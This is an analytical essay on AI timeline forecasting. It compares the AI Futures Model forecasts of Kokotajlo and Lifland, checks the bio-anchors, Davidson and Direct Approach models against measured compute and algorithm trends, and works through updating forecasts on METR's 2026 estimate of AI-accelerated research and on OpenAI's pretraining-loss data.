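Forecasters who agree on a model still adjust its results, and these adjustments can add more to the gap between their forecasts than all their differences in parameters. In December 2025, the model's median for the AC was late 2029 with Kokotajlo's parameters and late 2030 with Lifland's. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, while Lifland moved his to mid-2032. Of the roughly 30 months between their final medians, about 12 came from their parameters and 18 from Lifland's adjustment.

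The split had changed by April, when their final medians were mid-2028 and mid-2030, about 24 months apart, and their median-parameter dates were 17 months apart. The other seven months or so come from both the adjustments and the difference between a median-parameter date and the median of the simulations. Separating the two would require a full set of simulations for each man's parameters.

As with the previous model, Lifland was mainly allowing for unknown mistakes. He had forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 when that model gave December 2028, and was glad of the later date after the corrections. The habit is reasonable, but the evidence since then supports it less, because unknown mistakes have now pushed the forecasts in both directions. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier,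 even the model's most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

Adjusting a model's dates can also widen the gap between two forecasters at one milestone and narrow it at the next. According to the AI Futures Project, in January 2026 Lifland's final median for the AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AI that matches top experts was a year and a half earlier. He thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after the AC because it left out automated hardware research and automation of the wider economy. His final date for expert-level AI was January 2035, and Kokotajlo's was December 2030. If Lifland had kept the model's date, the gap would have been about five and a half years instead of four.

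A larger model could turn some of these reasons into parameters, such as a shortage of training data, which Lifland allowed for by hand. Intuition would be harder to include. In April, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference outside the parameters was a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that extending recent progress in coding agents led to an AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, and Lifland felt it would take longer.

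Kokotajlo had described the same feeling in December. He couldn't believe that the AC was more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He suspected that his intuitions were wrong and mostly went with the model, but he gave them some weight because they had served him well over the past decade. When Opus 4.6 impressed him early in 2026, he changed a parameter, the horizon an AC needs. If he had instead moved his final date by hand, the same impression would have shown up in the remainder. Whether a disagreement counts as one about parameters or one about intuition therefore depends partly on where the forecaster makes the adjustment, and intuition may have played a large part even when the remainder is small.

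A reader of the August update told the AI Futures Project that if Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't persuade each other, studying their work probably wouldn't change the reader's own mind much either. Another found it more interesting that people with similar information expected such different speeds. Dividing the gap helps the first reader because someone who finds a 125-year requirement absurd can take about 14 months off Lifland's April date without deciding whose feeling about coding agents to trust.

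### The same date for different reasons

Dividing the gap is useful even when two forecasts nearly agree, because large disagreements about the parameters can largely cancel. In the uplift formula, 1.2x today with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives a wait of 23.0 months, and 4x with a doubling time of eight months gives 21.3. Going from the first forecast to the second, the slower doubling adds 20.8 months and the higher starting point takes off 22.5, averaged over the two orders in which the parameters can be changed.

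Different settings can also produce similar dates in the full model. It put the AC around the start of 2040 when each doubling of the time horizon was only 1% easier than the last. It gave about the same date when doublings got easier at the original rate but the current one took 9.5 months. It gave August 2040 with the highest required horizon the slider allowed, doublings that were each 5% easier than the last, and a current doubling time of six months.

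Comparing later milestones wouldn't have exposed the difference, because once the AC arrives at about the same time, the model continues in much the same way. Superintelligence arrived in March 2044 in the first case, February 2044 in the second and November 2044 in the third, a little over four years after the AC each time.

The disagreement would show up much sooner in the time horizons. Suppose the forecaster in the first case starts from a doubling time of 5.5 months, the median that both Kokotajlo and Lifland used that December. That forecaster should expect horizons to grow about 20-fold in two years. The forecaster with the 9.5-month doubling time should expect only about sevenfold growth, even though later doublings get easier. After a new measurement, one forecaster could keep the 2040 forecast while the other would have to abandon it.

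People can also agree about the measurements and still disagree widely about the date. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But a person can have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability, which Epoch AI describes as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. In the AI Futures Model, that dispute would mostly appear as a difference in the required horizon, with little difference in the doubling time. Two such forecasters could see the trend continue for years as they both expected and come no closer to agreeing on when the AC will arrive.

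## How the ranges of earlier compute-based models held up

Some published ranges for timeline parameters are now old enough to check against what happened. The best ones to check come from models that estimate how much computing power it would take to train a very capable AI and when a developer could afford it. The idea predates modern AI. According to the AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the number of operations a brain performs per second. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same kind of comparison around 2000 and got dates in the late 2020s, which look much better today.

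### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI explains the report's four main parameters in a guide.

The compute requirement is the most uncertain parameter. It is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and estimated that amount in six ways, called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor is the computation all nervous systems have done since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes an AI with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The three neural network anchors assume an AI that uses about as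 much computing power as a brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI has helped, which is up to 17 minutes for the short anchor, up to 12 days for the medium one and up to 32 years for the long one.

The other three parameters determine how fast developers approach the requirement. Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, effective compute grows about 2.5x a year (1.3 doublings) until spending reaches that cap.

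Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and reached 90% only after 2100. The date depends heavily on the compute requirement. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives the model's date as 2043 for a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, 2050 for 10³⁶ and 2062 for 10³⁹. Cotra rounded the model's median to 2050 for her own estimate, then moved it to 2040 in 2022. According to Epoch AI, part of that ten-year shift came from her lowering the bar for what counts as transformative.

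In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the forecast growth rates with later data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year in the early 2020s. This was faster than Cotra's long-run rate because she expected a rapid build-up before 2025. According to Epoch AI's data, effective compute actually grew 10.7x a year. Physical computing power alone grew 3.6x a year, and algorithms became 3x as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3x.

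Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Algorithms account for a factor of 65, and the remaining factor of 3.5 comes mostly from longer training runs, which neither forecast included. Alexander finds that both forecasts were close on spending and hardware prices, so they roughly predicted the huge investment in data centres.

The table shows how the faster growth changes when training runs would reach Cotra's anchors. The projection starts from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and uses a constant growth rate.

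| Anchor | Central estimate, FLOP | Cotra's weight | Date at 2.5x a year | Date at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short | 10³² | 15% | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2046 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2066 | 2037 |

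(Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.)

The medium anchor, which has the most weight, moves 18 years earlier. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would move it 14 years earlier, to 2035. This supports Alexander's view that fixing one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. The last dates in the right-hand column are probably too early, because spending can't keep growing so fast.

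Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. The six dates span 33 years at Cotra's long-run rate and 12 years at the measured rate. Critics argued at length about whether evolution or a human lifetime was a sensible comparison, but the growth rate got much less attention, even though it affects how far a wrong choice of anchor shifts the forecast date.

Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model, and she expected many readers to want to change it. Her main source was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because, she reasoned, researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold between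 tasks, and that it is slow on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Her adjustment was reasonable, but she should have shortened the halving time instead of lengthening it.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson kept Cotra's basic approach and added the effect of AI on research and on the economy. His milestone is much more demanding than the AC. It is AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, where "readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

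Davidson varied each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value and found two that mattered most for the length of takeoff, which he defines as the time from 20% to 100% automation. One is the compute needed to train AI that can do every task using 2020 algorithms, and his best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP. The other is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute that AI needs than AI that can do only 20% of the tasks. His best guess was 10,000x, but he considered anything from 10x to 100,000,000x plausible. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute, and he thought two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000x. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested only about 100x.

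If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but makes full automation arrive earlier, because AI can do 20% of tasks sooner and then helps with research for longer. Davidson calls settings "aggressive" when they produce a fast takeoff, so a narrow gap counts as aggressive even though it delays full automation.

| Compute for full automation | Gap | Date in Cotra's model | Date in Davidson's model |
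|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 1,000x | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 10,000x | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 1,000,000x | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson gives the difference in the last row as eight years, not 12, so one of those figures must be wrong. The two parameters change together in this table, and the wider gap offsets some of the delay from the higher requirement. The higher requirement alone would move the date by more than the 12 years between 2038 and 2050.

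Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations varying all the parameters. They gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2029, a median of 2043, and a 90% date of 2100 or later. When he lowered the median requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved to 2033 and the 90% date to 2054. The 2033 median, which he published in 2023 as an alternative for readers who thought his requirement too high, is close to many current forecasts.

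The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have both advanced faster since then than Davidson expected, and that with updated inputs his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It gives the original date as 2040 rather than the 2044 in the table, probably because the 2040 figure allows for AI making up for a smaller training run by working longer on each problem. Davidson estimated that this would make the date about five years earlier.

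Alexander cites a 2025 recalculation by John Crox that gives 2030, and attributes the change to Epoch AI's growth figures. But Crox also lowered the compute requirement, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He judged that the AIs of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks and used Davidson's gap to estimate how much more compute the rest would take. His 2030 is an average over several scenarios. In the central one, the two changes have these effects:

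| | Davidson's growth rates | Epoch AI's growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

The two changes interact, so adding their separate effects would give a date around the end of 2026, about two years earlier than making both changes together. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the lower requirement accounts for about seven years of the shift and the faster growth for four or five. So most of the revision rests on Crox's judgment about what AI could do in 2024, and the rest on measured trends.

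### Epoch's Direct Approach and GATE

The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in 2023, uses the measured performance of language models instead of comparisons with the brain. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains how it works. A judge reads scientific text and tries to tell whether a human or an AI wrote it. A scaling law, which relates an AI's performance to its size and training data, predicts how much text an ideal judge would need to be 90% sure. If a human judge would need more than a whole paper to be that sure, the model classifies the AI as good enough at science to be transformative.

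The human slowdown factor is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell AI writing from human writing. To fool a human judge for the length of a 5,000-word paper, an AI only has to fool an ideal judge for 500 words if the factor is 10, or 50 words if it is 100. A higher factor therefore lowers the training compute required and brings the date forward. Epoch AI gave the factor an 80% range of 6.6 to 433. It didn't measure the factor, though it described an experiment that could.

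| Setting | Median date |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's settings | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| AI must pass as human over ten times as much text | 2057 |

Convergence Analysis ran the last three settings and considered none of them wildly implausible. Changes toward earlier dates had much less effect, and the earliest median it could produce was 2025. The model assumes that the largest training run so far, about 10²⁵ FLOP, was not enough for transformative AI, which limits how early optimistic settings can move the median.

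The Direct Approach estimated algorithmic progress better than Cotra or Davidson did. Its starting rate of 2.5x a year, based on computer vision, is close to the 3x in Alexander's comparison. But this doesn't test the slowdown factor, which can move the median by more than forty years. Someone who set that factor at 2 to 5 in 2023 would have no reason to abandon an estimate of 2076 just because algorithms improved as expected.

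GATE, a later Epoch AI model, sets the compute requirement as Cotra did and, like Davidson's model, lets automation speed up research. According to the AI Futures Project, it gives 2034 when every parameter is set to its median, though the median of its full distribution could be different. That is almost the same date as Davidson's model gives with only the growth rates corrected, but the models differ in other ways, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

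### Wrong values, narrow ranges and missing mechanisms

A wrong value is the easiest of these errors to correct. If Cotra had used 3x a year for algorithmic progress, her model would have given a much earlier date with no other changes. But a forecaster in 2020 who saw a median in the mid-2030s might have decided that the compute requirement was too low and raised it.

Even without her adjustment, Cotra's evidence on algorithms would have produced a range too narrow to include the later rate of progress. Her sources gave times of 13 to 36 months for the required computation to halve, whereas efficiency growth of 3x a year halves it every 7.6 months. Davidson noted that most measurements implied a doubling of efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in using 2.5 years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer. A forecaster who tested every published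 value would still have missed the true one, because the studies didn't measure progress on the task that mattered.

Cotra's range of dates was very wide, almost entirely because of uncertainty about the compute requirement. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher whom Alexander quotes, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price of computation and for algorithmic efficiency. Because these two inputs were fixed, a sensitivity analysis couldn't show how much they mattered, as with the fixed inputs in Kwa's model.

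The Direct Approach uses a scaling law from DeepMind, which reported one coefficient as 411 with a standard error of 25. When Epoch AI tried to reproduce the result in 2024, it got 2,085 with a standard error of nearly 1,300. Epoch estimated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 data points for the precision it reported, and thought DeepMind had about 400. Convergence Analysis put the corrected law into a separate version of the forecasting code, and the median moved from 2054 to 2044. Anyone who had varied the coefficient only within DeepMind's error bars would have concluded that it hardly affected the median.

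Varying a model's parameters doesn't show the effect of a mechanism the model leaves out. Cotra's model left out AI's contribution to AI research, and Davidson estimated that including it brings the date about six years closer. This omission explains little of her error up to 2025, because AI had barely begun to speed up research by then. It matters more for the remaining years. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up at 1.7x. An omission can also make a forecast too early, as when the model behind *AI 2027* ignored diminishing returns.

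Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Cotra's report, expected a new approach to AI, which the report also left out, to make her calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, since progress has mostly followed the scaling laws. But Yudkowsky also argued that the date should be earlier either way, because if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better first. So far he looks right that the date should be earlier.

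### What the record can show

Spending and hardware prices are the easiest inputs to check against measurements so far, and Cotra and Davidson forecast both well. Algorithmic progress is harder to check because its measured speed depends so much on the task, but the forecast of 1.3x a year was too low by any recent estimate.

We can't yet score these models' compute requirements or arrival dates. Effective compute probably passed Cotra's lifetime anchor around 2025 without producing transformative AI, which counts against the lowest requirements but doesn't help choose among the higher ones. The Direct Approach gave transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence is not evidence of a bad forecast. If full automation arrives in 2030, Davidson's median will have been 13 years too late, but the date will still fall just inside his 10th-to-90th percentile range.

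Some of these four models also share inputs or methods, so they aren't independent tests. Davidson took his distribution for the compute requirement and his rate of algorithmic progress from Cotra, and GATE uses her method for the requirement. If a shared input is wrong, it can make several forecasts wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will have made each look more reliable than it was.

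Even a correct date wouldn't show that a forecaster had the right parameters. In the table of anchors, the lifetime anchor with growth of 2.5x a year gives 2033, and the long neural network anchor with growth of 10.7x a year gives 2034, although it requires a billion times as much compute. If AGI arrived in 2033, both forecasts would look accurate, even though the growth data already rule out the slower rate.

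## Revising the parameters when new evidence arrives

A forecaster who has run a model thousands of times can revise the forecast without rerunning the model. Each run has its own parameter values and predicts quantities that people can later measure, such as how much AI speeds up research in a given month. When a measurement arrives, the forecaster keeps only the runs that match it and calculates the new median date from them, a method statisticians call conditioning.

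This invented example uses the three-parameter uplift formula. Uplift starts at 1.5x, 2x or 3x, and the gain over 1x doubles every 3, 4, 6 or 12 months. All twelve combinations are equally likely. The AC arrives when uplift reaches 33x, which is close to the 32x in the full AI Futures Model and keeps the number of doublings whole. Each cell gives the uplift after one year, then the months from the start until the AC.

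| Uplift at the start | Doubling in 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 9x, 18 months (kept) | 5x, 24 months | 3x, 36 months | 2x, 72 months |
| 2x | 17x, 15 months (kept) | 9x, 20 months (kept) | 5x, 30 months | 3x, 60 months |
| 3x | 33x, 12 months | 17x, 16 months (kept) | 9x, 24 months (kept) | 5x, 48 months |

After a year, a study estimates uplift at 12x and rules out anything below 8x or above 20x. That leaves five combinations of parameter values. The median wait for the AC, counted from the start, falls from 24 months to 18, so the median arrival is now six months away.

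This measurement changes the forecaster's estimates of both parameters. The chance that the gain doubles every 3 or 4 months rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that uplift started at 3x rises from 33% to 40%. The parameters were independent before the study but are now correlated. A starting uplift of 1.5x requires a doubling time of 3 months, while 3x requires 4 or 6 months.

The correlation can remove a crux. Before the study, someone sure that uplift started at 1.5x would have had a median of 30 months, and someone sure of 3x would have had 20. Afterwards their medians are 18 and 20, because anyone who believes in the lower start must now also believe in faster growth. Changing one parameter alone would now also be a mistake, because a start of 1.5x with a six-month doubling time gives 3x after a year, which the study has ruled out.

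Few real measurements rule anything out completely. A more careful version keeps every run and reweights it:

new weight of a run ∝ old weight × P(measurement | run).

The new median is the date by which half the total weight has reached the milestone.

### METR's estimate of faster progress

In November 2026, the AI Futures group revised its forecasts mainly because of one estimate, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report compares Anthropic's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for just over eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

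The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores included models Anthropic never released, which METR could date by the day most employees got access. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most fitted the data about equally well. Using models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

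Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

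Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters who update on the estimate are therefore relying on METR's judgment as well as on data.

Anthropic itself provides some support. Brinsa writes that the private version of its August report put the central estimate of the speed-up just below 2x and called a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in that report. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

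### From twice as fast to 1.7x

The AI Futures Model calculates how much AI speeds up progress, so the forecasters needed to know how much of METR's figure was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues put AI's part at 1.7x. One way to get this is to attribute 80% of the extra speed to AI, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives quite different results for other readings of the data.

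| Basis | Total speed-up | AI's part at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| High figure that would not surprise METR | 3x | 2.6x |

If AI accounted for only half of the 1.9x, its part would be about 1.45x.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a speed-up in overall progress also implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Training compute isn't growing any faster, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, researchers' work has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so this speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the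 pace. Cotra guesses that researchers' work is now sped up about 10x, but considers much higher or lower figures plausible.

That is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff reported on average for the company's best internal model. But they answered by emoji in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

The 1.7x figure constrains a combination of parameters, as the study in the invented example did. In Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7x speed-up needs a labour uplift of 3.7x if the labour exponent is 0.55, and nearly 11x if it is 0.3. Both fit the observation. If uplift is already 11x, an AC may be close, but extra labour speeds up progress rather little. If uplift is 3.7x, coding automation has further to go, and each step will speed up progress more.

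### The forecasts of 10 November

In August, even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the group's most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues left the model and its parameter distributions unchanged, kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, and compared the result with those of several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
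|---|---|
| Full model, filtered on 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Full model, filtered on 1.2x in May 2026 as well | Later than February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software progress can sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
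| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The row on uplift per index point has two dates because nobody knows how much AI was helping a year earlier. The method gives December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, and July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation at that time. The second date is earlier because uplift must have grown faster over the year if it started from almost nothing.

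All the authors now think a SAR is likely in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas in August even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single influence.

The update seems to have brought Kokotajlo and Lifland much closer together. An AC should come no later than a SAR, so anyone who expects a SAR in 2027 should have a median for the AC before January 2028. In August, Lifland's median was January 2030, so it has moved at least two years earlier. The gap between his median and Kokotajlo's was 26 months then and can hardly be more than 13 now. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens after the SAR, judging by the authors' 30-point spread on expert-level AI.

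Lifland and colleagues examined both the model's parameters and its structure for the cause of its error, but reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates is how the model treats coding shortly before the AC. The method based on index points implies that each point has recently added more uplift than earlier ones did, which may explain the error. An automation curve that is too shallow near the top would understate this increase, and a forecaster could correct it with a steeper curve. A bigger change would be needed if research sped up through some route that the model leaves out.

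### When the observation is in the far tail

It is hard to condition a model on an observation to which it assigned less than a 4% chance, because few simulation runs match the observation. If 4% of 10,000 runs match, 400 are left, and their median could by chance fall anywhere from about the 45th to the 55th percentile of the distribution it is meant to estimate. Running more simulations would narrow that range.

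It doesn't fix the selection of unusual runs. Most simulations that reach 1.7x by November do so because several parameters are extreme at once, and they tend to be runs in which progress is about to take off. In the group's own results, also requiring 1.2x in May made the dates later, because runs that matched 1.7x alone had typically grown more steeply than that. Even a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is fast, with the gain doubling about every 3.3 months.

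In the median case among the surviving runs, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which looks rather high given the public evidence. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". In Anthropic's test of research decisions, the best models improved on strong human choices only about a fifth of the time. Neither result measures average taste, so they don't refute the surviving runs, but one could add a limit on taste to the filter. If hardly any run could then reach 1.7x, AI must be speeding up research in some way that the model doesn't include.

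A result that was unlikely under the model should also increase doubt about the model's structure. Suppose that in August a forecaster gave the model a 90% chance of being roughly right and an alternative a 10% chance, and that a 1.7x speed-up was 4% likely under the model and 40% likely under the alternative. After the forecaster sees 1.7x, the model's weight is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and the alternative's is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the alternative is now slightly more likely. If nobody has specified the alternative, the filtered simulations don't include the dates it would give.

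The observation could also be wrong. Filtering on 1.7x treats it as nearly exact, but METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3x. Suppose a model gives AI's part a 40% chance of being 1.1x, 40% of being 1.3x, 16% of being 1.5x and 4% of being 1.7x, and that METR's result would be three times as likely at 1.3x as at 1.1x, seven times as likely at 1.5x and ten times as likely at 1.7x. Reweighting raises the chance of 1.7x from 4% to only 13%, and most of the remaining probability is on 1.3x and 1.5x. These numbers are invented, but they show how much ignoring measurement error could contribute to the February 2027 date.

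The 1.7x result was above the speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x that Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated at least 1.5x, so the result was not a complete outlier by November. The simpler methods are also a useful check, since most of them don't depend on which simulations survive. They give dates five to sixteen months later than the filtered model, and the authors' own forecast of 2027 is closer to those dates than to February. Their shared weakness is that nearly all of them rely on data from one company.

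### Other explanations for the faster trend

Critics have mostly accepted that Anthropic's scores rose faster and disputed the cause. In a post on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) responds to METR's report by comparing companies. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Coding agents can't explain OpenAI's speedup because they weren't good enough in 2024, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method later.

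Matheus Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, suspects that the acceleration is temporary because companies are expanding methods that are expensive to scale but started from a very low base. He adds that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers real help.

A result from Epoch AI fits both arguments. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, an index built from a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions, which may be why progress on the index didn't speed up.

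For late 2025, the timing supports the critics' explanation, and METR largely agrees with them. They disagree about why the pace has stayed high since then. The critics can't respond directly to METR's reasons for crediting AI, because those are redacted, but the critics' explanation can be tested. OpenAI's scores rose steadily at the new rate after 2024. If Anthropic's rate doubled for the same reason, its scores should keep rising at about twice the old rate in 2027, whereas growing help from AI should make them rise faster still.

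Others have asked whether the pace of progress changed for good or whether there was just one large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a jump, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. If AI is again responsible for 80% of that speedup, its contribution would be 1.5x, which is still well above what Greenblatt had expected.

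### The fall in pretraining loss

Later in November, a different kind of measurement, pretraining loss, seemed to show an even larger acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. It is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code.

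*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In nine months at the new rate, loss falls by 0.12, more than it would in four years at the old rate.

Putting a factor of seven into a timelines model would be a mistake. If loss falls by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and the slow years correspond to the usual growth of about 10x a year, then the new slope implies that effective compute is growing by a factor of more than ten million a year. That is hard to believe, so either the slow years were unusually slow for OpenAI's base models, or loss on this sample doesn't follow effective compute so simply.

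There is public evidence for the slow years. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described the model Spud, which came out around the time the trend broke, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it had already built up. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

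Two years at 0.022 a year plus nine months at 0.156 a year lower the loss by roughly 0.16 over 2.75 years, or 0.059 a year. Spreading the gains over the period of research that produced them thus reduces the factor from seven to less than three. Even the lower factor is probably too high, since the old rate includes the stalled years.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Epoch index was rising by 15 points a year, so that difference equals about a year and a half of progress, much of which came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He considers loss useful for forecasting how strong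 a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

The reverse problem is that the loss of OpenAI's models has broken its trend while two benchmark-based indices, Epoch's and METR's, have stayed on trend. On 5 December, METR hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use additional output, so tests that don't draw on this ability could miss part of an improvement (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Until someone tests this hypothesis, the loss data are a reason to allow for faster growth in software efficiency in 2027, but weak evidence that AI is causing the faster growth.

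### Observations that would move each crux

Evidence is most useful to two forecasters if they write down what they expect before it arrives. They also need to agree on who will measure it, since an emoji poll and a randomised trial can give results that differ several-fold for the same staff.

Better measurements are possible for several of the cruxes. In its review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR recommended a larger sample, finer-grained answers and different framing. METR's *Notes* page lists a study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of whether discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security have sped up, and another that separates human from AI contributions to a public contest in training a small language model quickly. According to another note there, maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated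 tests in a standard benchmark, which bears on the horizon an AC needs.

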